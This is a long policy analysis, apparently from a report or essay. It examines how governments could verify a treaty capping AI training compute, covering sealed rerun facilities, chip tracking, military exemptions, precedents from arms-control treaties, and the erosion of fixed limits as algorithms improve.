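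*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on the link between a data center and the outside world to record everything that passes. The paper's earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), explains that the device would also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their address labels, so that a company couldn't use them to smuggle out the results of a secret job.

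Inspectors would then choose some of the recorded jobs at random. The company would bring the original files to a sealed facility, which would check them against the codes, run the jobs again and compare the results. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the facility would disclose only the kind of result both sides had agreed on in advance, such as "match" or "no match". Inspectors would learn whether the company had described its work truthfully without seeing the model, the data or the customers' questions.

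Inspectors can catch a secret training run by having a sealed facility rerun a small random sample of a data center's work. A data center with 100,000 H100s performs 72 million chip-hours of work (one chip working for one hour) in a 30-day month. If each H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, as the MIRI draft assumes, a secret run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 278,000 chip-hours, or 0.39 percent of the month's work. If the company disguises the run as ordinary customer service, those chip-hours will not match when the sealed facility reruns them. A check of one random chip-hour therefore has a 99.61 percent chance of missing the run, and *n* checks miss it with probability 0.9961^*n*. That probability falls to 1 percent after about 1,200 checks, which a sealed facility with only 16 H100s could finish in about three days.

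| Size of the hidden run | Share of the month's work | Chip-hours to re-run for a 99% chance of detection | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the ceiling) | 0.39% | 1,200 | 3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit on retraining old models) | 0.039% | 12,000 | 1 month |
| 10^22 FLOP (approval threshold) | 0.0039% | 119,000 | 10 months |

Catching a run one-hundredth the size takes a hundred times as much checking. The facility would need about 170 H100s, a tiny fraction of the site's total, to finish the checking in the last row within the month.

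Harmless errors could cause more trouble than the cost. Suppose glitches cause one in every thousand honestly reported chip-hours to fail to match. At a site that obeyed every rule, 1,200 checks would then have about a 70 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would want an explanation, and the company might have to reveal more to provide it. Governments would need to agree beforehand how many mismatches to tolerate and what to do if there are more, or every glitch could lead to a dispute over access.

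They would also have to agree on whose computers to use in the sealed facility. The company would fear a hidden transmitter in the inspectors' computers, and the inspectors would fear faked results from the company's. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides build and guard the facility together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the powerful computers that re-run the work separate from the small, simple devices that compare results and control what leaves. Each side would rely only on devices it could secure itself.

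A small leak would still matter for some secrets. If a flaw let out 1,000 bits a second, stealing the trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-page description of a new training method would take about four minutes. So a sealed facility can protect weights and large datasets much more easily than it can protect ideas.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets the chip itself do part of this checking. The chip encrypts data so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and it issues a signed statement of which software it is running. An inspector could learn that a chip had run an approved program without seeing the model or the customer's data. A company could also prove claims about a model's general design without revealing its weights or all of its code, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*,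 a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI.

Some leading AI chips already have these features, and companies have commercial reasons to use them because customers also want proof that nobody is reading their data. Apple has run part of its AI service on a similar principle since 2024.

The weakness is that both governments must trust the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing would rely on statements signed by hardware that an American company designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied there were any, but the episode suggests that Chinese officials might distrust a treaty that depended on such chips.

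### Why chemical companies said yes

Chemical companies had many of the same worries as AI companies, because an inspector could learn a plant's recipes, capacity and customers. But the industry joined discussions on the Chemical Weapons Convention years before governments finished it in 1992. Companies opened plants for trial inspections and helped write the confidentiality rules. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the main American chemical trade association lobbied for it.

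The association had a financial reason. Treaty members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, on the condition that samples taken in the United States could not go to foreign laboratories. The MIRI draft's ban on removing data is similar.

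In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies opposed routine visits because seeing a production process or a microbial strain might help a competitor. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to catch cheaters.

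The second complaint made the first more persuasive. A chemical arsenal requires tons of material, and inspectors can test for a fixed list of substances. But a biological weapon can start from a tiny sample, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. As Harack and colleagues explain, inspectors would have had to learn a lot about civilian biotechnology to tell the difference. Companies would therefore have risked more secrets for less assurance. The rejection had other causes too. The United States had its own biodefense work to protect, and the new Bush administration disliked several other international agreements.

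An AI treaty could resemble either case. A limit on training compute is closer to the chemical treaty, because chips can be counted, a dangerous training run needs a lot of them, and inspectors can use a sealed facility to answer a narrow question. A ban on research is closer to the biological protocol, because a dangerous idea can be small and inspectors would have to understand a company's work to recognize it. The MIRI draft contains both, and AI companies would have much better grounds to resist the research ban.

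AI developers, though, have less financial reason to cooperate than chemical companies did. The chemical treaty left the industry free to make nearly everything it sold, while a development ceiling would forbid a frontier company's next product, a loss that even perfect secrecy would not make up for. Chip companies might have more reason to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, American companies might be able to sell into markets that export controls now close.

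### What AI companies have said

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits, but they did not say who the inspectors should be. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had given American and British government experts access that ordinary users do not get, and that the experts had found weaknesses the companies then fixed. Those experts worked for friendly governments and were helping to improve the companies' products, so their access is weak evidence of how the companies would treat Chinese officials.

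Domestic audits could give companies some practice with inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors get deep but secure access to developers' private information. The think tank IFP wants the US government's AI testing center to run a verification consortium with industry, build trial equipment and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. This work would be the nearest equivalent to the chemical industry's trial inspections. Companies could find out what an inspector sees and object to particular procedures while there was still time to change them.

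## What happens to military and intelligence computing?

A treaty could let armed forces keep most of their uses of AI secret, but it would have to cover their data centers. An exemption would free defense ministries from the treaty's limits, and they have the strongest temptation to exceed those limits because they have money, secrecy and a rival to worry about. But covering military computing would also give them good reason to block the treaty.

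Friedman asks who would inspect infrastructure linked to the military. He suggests managed access to declared civilian clusters. That may be enough for the modest measures he favors, such as notifications and shared tests of dangerous capabilities, but a ceiling enforced only at civilian sites would restrict companies without restricting militaries.

### How large would the gap be?

An exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, if each chip runs at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

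| Exempt H100s | Cost at MIRI's price | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The site in the middle row would cost far less than a destroyer and draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, which a large military base could supply.

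The danger comes from a site that nobody checks for months. One 28-hour run would not be a disaster, because DeepSeek used three times as much compute for V3, which anyone can download. A successful run also follows many experiments, and if those raised the total compute tenfold, the project would take 12 days. In a year, though, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 300 times the ceiling.

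Negotiators could try to limit the exemption by allowing each country a small number of unmonitored military chips. But to ensure that these chips, linked together, would take at least a year to reach the ceiling, they could allow only about 32, too few to be of much use to an army.

The treaty's parties would also have to decide which sites count as military. Armed forces rent commercial computing and use commercial models, so a government could put a company's data center under a defense contract and call it exempt. China encourages its technology companies to work with its army, so Beijing could make the same claim for many sites in China.

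### What armed forces would be giving up

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. The MIRI draft would let the Pentagon keep using existing models this way, because running a finished model is not training. It would deny the Pentagon the next, larger model, and officers who rely on Maven might consider that a serious loss.

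The Pentagon is also reorganizing around autonomous weapons. In a November 30 memo, officials set October 1, 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the officials expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers.

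This is weaker evidence about a ceiling than it may seem, because cheap drones carry small chips and the models that steer them are probably far below 10^24 FLOP. A government could build many drones and still honor the ceiling. But the command would give the Pentagon another senior officer with a reason to oppose foreign oversight of military AI.

Governments have found it hard to agree even on rules without inspectors. UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with a pledge to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, were opposed. The 128 member states must all agree, and they left open whether to make the rules binding.

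The American position on autonomous weapons in Geneva suggests that Washington would resist a binding limit on military AI. But a country that gives up an autonomous weapon loses something useful on the battlefield now, whereas a limit on military AI would also give it protection from a rival's superintelligence, and from its own, if its leaders believe in that danger.

### The MIRI draft's compromise

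The draft does not exempt armed forces. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies no matter who owns the chips, but Article VII, paragraph 5, allows different methods of checking. The technical body would consider how likely a site was to be used for AI and how sensitive it was for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits.

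The draft treaty seems to have become more favorable to the armed forces on this point. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, allowed for different treatment in the same paragraph but did not mention reduced access.

Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and they hope lighter monitoring will make the agreement more acceptable. They admit it could also hurt the agreement if people saw it as unfair. A company with inspectors living on site would object that the army's data center had only sensors. A country with little military computing would open nearly all its computing to the stricter monitoring, while the United States and China could keep much of theirs under the lighter rules.

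The larger problem is that the compromise relies on automated checks the drafters do not yet trust. If governments strictly applied the rule that operators must switch off chips nobody can verify, a military site would now have to either admit foreign inspectors or shut down its AI chips. A defense ministry would probably refuse both. If negotiators gave way, the site would in effect be exempt.

Washington could veto any order to use the draft's remote switches. But military planners would worry about a flaw that let China trigger the switches during a war, and a veto would not prevent that.

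Several ordinary terms also fit armed forces badly. The draft suggests, for example, that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Under the earlier version's definitions, a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 server is large enough to be covered, so one on a warship or in a field headquarters would be a covered cluster that moves. Members could report emergency transfers as soon as practicable instead of giving the usual 14 days' notice, and an army at war would probably call most of its movements emergencies.

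Finally, a rival could use the register of chips to choose targets. Scher and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed under START I to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms. Those governments could accept the risk partly because their missile submarines remained hidden at sea. A country that kept all its military AI in declared buildings would have no hidden reserve.

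### What existing agreements exclude

Like China, the United States has no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to admit inspectors. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites anyway, except those with direct national security significance. The offer was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). It showed them that inspection would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

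The same exclusion appears in the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA designed after discovering how much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program it had missed. The United States signed its version in 1998. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, told the Senate that the United States could invoke the exclusion without explanation and the IAEA could not challenge it. A Pentagon official said the United States could turn inspectors away "anytime, anyplace".

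Congress then made part of the exclusion mandatory. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site under the protocol, or open it to IAEA inspection, if the site has direct national security significance.

The exclusion probably made American ratification possible. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President George W. Bush (2002) gave it as a reason for his confidence in the protocol. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that the exclusion and managed access together met their security concerns. Even with both, Pentagon worries delayed the legislation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.

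It also left inspectors with little to find in the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged this, and the administration told the committee that an inspection was very unlikely. A State Department official defended the inspections as serving a "political purpose", and a Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association that ratification mainly set a good example. The committee did find that the American signature had been a significant factor in many other countries' early decisions to accept the protocol.

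The exclusion greatly weakened the American version of the protocol but didn't defeat the protocol's purpose, which was to catch secret weapons programs in countries that had promised not to have any. Everyone already knew the United States had nuclear weapons. An AI ceiling would be aimed mainly at the United States and China, so the same exclusion would exempt the most important sites from inspection.

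U.S. law allows the president to refuse a Chemical Weapons Convention inspection on national security grounds, and this exception is more damaging in principle. The treaty itself contains no right to refuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Critics feared that using the exception would put the United States in violation, and that even unused it would encourage other countries to pass similar laws.

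It is less clear that this exception made the treaty possible. The Senate attached 28 agreed conditions when it approved the treaty in April 1997, and the Congressional Research Service does not list a presidential right of refusal among them. A month later, the Senate passed the bill containing that right, so some senators may have been counting on it. There is also little evidence of how the exception works in practice, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

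The American military did admit inspectors to some very sensitive places. Inspectors began continuously monitoring the plants destroying chemical weapons on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and at Tooele in Utah, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Pentagon could accept this because it had already decided to give up those weapons, but it has not decided to give up AI.

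Europe's AI rules avoid the problem by leaving defense out. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defense and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect national security. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. These exclusions probably helped both texts pass, particularly in the EU, whose treaties leave national security to member states. Both texts could still serve their main aims, which were to protect people's rights and regulate products. But because of the exclusions, neither text is evidence that governments would accept limits on military AI.

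Treaties that limit weapons are a better comparison, because they cannot exempt the military. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required navies to scrap dozens of capital ships, and START I led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. START I inspectors counted particular weapons and had no general right to study the rest of a base. An AI treaty would have to define what inspectors may check just as narrowly.

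### Can inspectors look only for training?

Supporters of a ceiling can tell armed forces that inspectors need to know whether anyone is conducting a large training run, and that they can often find this out without learning what a finished model is doing. For example, a military data center with slow cables between its chips could analyze satellite pictures but could hardly train a frontier model, and an inspector could check the cables without seeing the pictures. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous.

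The argument works well for sites that only run finished models, and it even leaves room for adapting those models to military work. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. An army could therefore adapt a model with 100 billion parameters using about 17 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than 100,000 books, before reaching the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

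Above that threshold, the army would need approval from a rival's inspector, and secrecy would be much harder to keep. Scher and colleagues would require the technical body to protect classified data from disclosure, so they evidently expect its staff to see some.

Monitoring might also reveal when an army was preparing to fight. If a targeting center's power use jumped one night, a rival watching the meter might guess that an attack was coming. Inspectors could agree to receive readings a month late, but in that month a site with 10,000 H100s could do 26 times the computation of a forbidden run. Monthly totals would also hide the timing, but one such run would use about 4 percent of the month's capacity and could go unnoticed among ordinary work. Armed forces would need a device that reported suspected training runs immediately and revealed nothing else, and both sides would have to trust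 it.

Weapons laboratories are the hardest sites to check this way. MIRI's earlier version counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster. That would include El Capitan, which the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. El Capitan has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so on the draft's assumptions it could reach the ceiling in under seven hours.

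Simulations also need fast connections, so slow cables would not solve the problem. The draft would allow limits on numerical precision instead. Nuclear simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use 8 or 16 bits, so a laboratory might be able to disable the less precise modes and still run its simulations. But even at 64-bit precision, El Capitan performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach 10^24 operations in less than a week. Inspectors would still need some evidence of what it was computing, and Congress has already barred the IAEA from nuclear sites of this kind.

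All of these checks also depend on a government declaring the site. An intelligence agency with a secret cluster would have nothing to gain by declaring it, and under the current draft its government could veto a challenge inspection. Under the earlier version, a majority of a 15-member council could order one over the host's objection. The veto probably makes the treaty easier for defense ministries to accept, but it gives each of the two main powers much of the exemption the draft otherwise denies it.

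## Is the verification technology ready?

Inspectors could enforce a crude limit on declared data centers today if governments let them in. The equipment that would let them do this remotely, or with fewer and shorter visits, exists only as prototypes or designs.

This gap accounts for much of what critics dislike in the blueprints. A country that cannot check its rival's chips with instruments has to send people, so weak technology makes the entry terms more intrusive. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that most of the methods they survey need years of research, but that physical inspections and other kinds of access can often substitute for the missing tools. They conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed those agreements very soon. But they assume strong political will, so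 their conclusion doesn't show that governments would grant the access.

Plan A makes the same trade in its first year, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Owners of large data centers and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops while technicians install monitoring devices. Checking that nobody is training is easier than checking that everyone is training within a limit, so weak instruments can lead to stricter limits as well as stricter inspections.

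Better devices would do more to change what inspectors examine than to remove the need for inspectors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring equipment that technicians could add to existing chips. But someone would still have to watch continuously who enters the building, which devices they touch and whether the equipment's cables stay in place. Inspectors would also check random components. An American company would much prefer foreigners watching doors and cables to foreigners reading its code, but the difference would matter little to a senator who objects to any Chinese official in an American data center.

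### Finding the data centers

Governments can already find the largest sites, because satellites can photograph the buildings and sales records show who bought the chips. In Plan A, according to Hamamoto, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. There remain about 1 percent of chips sold that governments cannot trace to a location. Satellite images help them find half of these, and they offer cash and legal amnesty to the owners of the rest.

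These figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so 1 percent would be 2.8 million. A government that controlled those 2.8 million could finish a training run at MIRI's ceiling in about six minutes. Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because legal projects keep advancing and stay ahead of secret ones. Under the MIRI draft, legal projects do not advance, so inspectors need a much more complete count of chips.

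Small sites are the hardest to find, and Scher and colleagues expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100 H100s. A cluster of 100 draws about 70 kilowatts before cooling, less than a typical supermarket, and no existing instrument reliably detects such a site from outside.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to find secret data centers. This would work well for new chips, but the United States already has trouble tracking the ones it has sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, as underfunded and dependent on outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which would not fully close the funding gap. IAPS thinks the most practical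 methods for now rely on private companies working with the bureau. China might not accept an American exporter's word about American chips, so a treaty would need stronger verification.

### Confirming that the declared chips are still there

Once a government has declared a site, inspectors can count the chips and monitor the exits with cameras, using existing technology. They don't have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, an inspector who checked 460 random positions would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one gap, whether the building held 10,000 chips or 100,000.

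A register without visits would be much weaker. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own AI systems, but warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Replies to several servers can narrow down the area. The host would reveal only roughly where its chips were, and no inspector would have to enter the building.

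The method depends on keeping the key inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Existing chips would need an additional processor beside them. Ammann reports in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced American chips to prevent smuggling. Checks that catch smugglers may not stop a government, which has far more money and can work on the chips undisturbed.

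### Telling training from inference

The most practical method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. If the outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, it could send more than a million words of text every second. But frontier training needs to exchange model updates constantly, and one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send.

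Scher and Thiergart thought that minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limits on communication might have to tighten. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small data centers will become almost as efficient as training in one large one. If they are right, inspectors will have to watch small sites too.

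Memory wipes could help by making a secret training run keep losing its progress. Inspectors would periodically clear a machine's memory, confirm that it was empty and let the owner reload only approved software. Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds prototypes for Plan A, tested the method. Its *Memory Wipes* reports that a full wipe of an NVIDIA GB200 system would take about 24 hours because the disks are slow, but about 43 minutes without permanent storage. A data center that wiped every machine daily would lose all its working time with the disks in place and about 3 percent without them, so operators would have to move the disks elsewhere to make the method usable.

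Power meters are ready, but their readings are weak evidence on their own. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they can learn what each kind of work looks like in the power readings. Here too, giving inspectors more access would make up for the limits of the technology.

Network taps, devices that record the traffic between machines, would give much better evidence. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists some basic open engineering questions. For example, a tap on a fiber-optic cable diverts some of the light, and engineers do not yet know whether they would have to amplify the rest. It is also unclear whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. As a first step, Cankaya wants a demonstration at a site that only runs finished models.

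### Checking what a training run did

Verifying a rule about which data or methods a company may use takes far more evidence than verifying a rule about the size of a run, because inspectors have to know which model, data and code the chips processed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that total compute, or the split between training and inference, would reveal little about compliance with detailed rules, such as a list of approved models or a ban on certain uses. Its proposed system would record evidence that could identify every piece of AI work.

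Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs specialized monitoring hardware in the data centers and a sealed facility for rerunning work. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and secret military uses, so a less ambitious agreement might need less time.

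Even perfect records of a training run would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Inspectors would have to test the model, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still young. They expect minimal tools for proving that a company has submitted the right model to be available soon, though existing chips may not keep those tools secure against a hostile government. A treaty that limits compute avoids some of this problem, because compute is simpler to measure than danger. Baker and colleagues caution that negotiators would still need separate evidence that the limit reduced the risk they cared about.

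### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some features are common, but not secure enough against governments |
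| Network taps | External devices check traffic between chips | Prototypes |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Sensors exist; the secure system for analyzing the results does not |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Governments could start now |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their accounts | Governments could start now |
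| National intelligence | Spies and electronic surveillance look for undeclared work | In use |

Any layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own, according to Baker and colleagues, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, at least one would expose it seven times out of eight. In practice they would often fail together, because all three work less well against a small and loyal staff.

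Only the verification layers that depend on people are ready now. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty signed this year would therefore have to rely heavily on interviews and protection for informants. Beijing might find those harder to accept than a sensor, because they involve Chinese employees reporting on their own country to foreigners.

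Their conclusions also concern uses of thousands of chips over several months, a much larger scale than the MIRI draft's limits. Two thousand H100s running for three months could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, 16 times MIRI's ceiling. A country could be confident that its rival had no project of that size and still know very little about whether the rival was complying with the draft.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by the Safe AI Forum, divides verification into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, oversight means that people examine sites and records, proof means that companies supply technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure means that data centers contain equipment that monitors their use. Oversight is the most intrusive and the closest to ready. Proof could reveal the least information,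 but the methods that disclose nothing except compliance still take enormous amounts of computing.

The extra computing that proofs require may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because inspectors could demand proof for only a random sample of answers. If proving an answer took a million times as much computing as producing it, a data center that set aside 0.1 percent of its capacity could still prove one answer in a billion. Whether this would be enough depends on how much unapproved work could go undetected between samples.

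Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper's Chinese and Western authors do not speak for their governments, but their cooperation shows that Chinese and Western researchers can discuss verification in detail without first agreeing on a ceiling. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, supports records that reveal any tampering and that the developer does not hold alone. Such records are compatible with independent checks, but Dong does not discuss admitting Americans.

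### How far behind is the work?

Amodo Design has graded progress on the 17 pieces of engineering that Plan A's network taps and repeat computations would need. *Fides*, an open-source software project that tries to fill some of the gaps, reports the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, not 17, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, but most of the work is clearly not on track or not started.

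Two of the active projects concern ways to rerun AI work and compare the results. Work has not started on new kinds of taps, limits on connection speed, or software that produces identical results each time. The security of the computers that would rerun the work is not on track. The lack of work on connection limits is surprising, since Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that they would need only minor modifications. The limits may be technically simple but not yet developed because nobody has funded them.

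Some of the mathematics is further along than the hardware. In one *Fides* demonstration, a simulated device hid some training among ordinary work. One check had about a 46 percent chance of catching it, and ten checks raised that above 99.7 percent. But the data were artificial, and the program has never monitored a real chip.

Physical trials have begun. Amodo Design is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing several methods on racks of H100 servers. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the government-funded institute hosting the trial decides how to attack the equipment, and Lucid does not see the plan beforehand. The results will be public, including the failures. Both accounts come from companies with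 an interest in the field's success, but an independent attack could help persuade a skeptical government.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one secure hardware-enabled mechanism in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The mechanism would be a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip that could, for example, save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort for a broader system. A year later, Astral Codex Ten still put Plan A's monitoring technology one to two years away.

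The expected completion date has therefore moved back almost as fast as time has passed. The estimates may still be right, because they assumed a serious effort and most of the tasks have not had one. A government should count the estimated years from the day it funds the work.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a target for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At MIRI's price for chips, those limits would be roughly $300 million and $30 million for a site with 100,000 H100s. The paper's target for installation time is weeks or months, which would require factories to have the parts ready before governments signed an agreement.

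### Why a fixed limit weakens every year

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. To keep the permitted capability constant, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then have to fall to about 0.6, roughly the computing power of three high-end gaming graphics cards, and the 10^24 FLOP ceiling to about 3.7 × 10^22.

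If the limits stayed where they are, hidden clusters would become more dangerous without growing any easier to find.

| Hidden H100s | Could intelligence services find them? (Scher and colleagues) | Time to train a model at the 10^24 ceiling today | Time to reach the same capability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 10 hours |
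| 100 | Serious difficulty below this size | 4 months | 4 days |
| 16 | Serious difficulty; the draft does not require registration | 2 years | 27 days |

Models at today's ceiling are well behind the frontier, so the last column is less alarming than it looks. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need algorithms to improve a thousandfold to match a run of 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If they improve threefold a year, that would take a little over six years.

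But the threefold rate comes from research published in 2024, and progress may have sped up since, so basing a treaty on that estimate is risky. If the rate were now tenfold a year, the equivalent of the 16-chip limit would be 1.6 chips after one year and 0.016 after three. The thousandfold improvement would take three years instead of six.

The effect on small clusters could be weaker, because some improvements work only in large training runs and companies keep many of their best methods secret. The planners are also unsure about the effect on large projects. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (July 2026) estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. It attributes most of that uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

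### What could offset the erosion?

The MIRI draft's main answer is to restrict research on better algorithms. If a ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 16-chip limit would have to fall only to about 4.7 chips after three years. But the ban would make the treaty much harder to accept. Inspectors would have to question researchers and learn something about their work, which raises the strongest objections about free speech and trade secrets. AI systems already in use can also help invent algorithms, so a thorough ban would require checks on what people ask those systems to do, even if better cables and sensors had otherwise made it possible to leave customers' conversations alone.

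Adjustable thresholds would avoid some of that. Scher and colleagues allow the parties to change the limits after the agreement takes effect, so the parties could lower them as algorithms improve. But a government would be agreeing to limits it could not foresee. The first register would cover data centers and a few university laboratories. If the chip limit fell below one H100, the register would extend to small offices and private homes, and few legislators would vote for a treaty that might one day require inspections there. The parties might reasonably lower only the limit on training runs, but then inspectors would have no good way to check compliance outside declared sites.

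The AI Futures Project suggests encouraging research on methods that work well only at large scale, which would help legal projects in monitored data centers but not small hidden ones. Companies would find this much easier to accept than a ban. However, nobody knows whether regulators could steer research so precisely, and a country that seized its own large data centers would benefit too.

Funding verification research before a deal would be the easiest step to accept, because it requires neither a ceiling nor foreign inspectors. Amodo Design reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their companies could accept the tools and still oppose particular limits, so the request is only modest evidence of support for a treaty.

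Rivals have done such research together before. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Each side learned how the instruments performed before it had to depend on them. Two years later, a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force. The two countries had agreed on those limits before the experiment, though, while the United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI.

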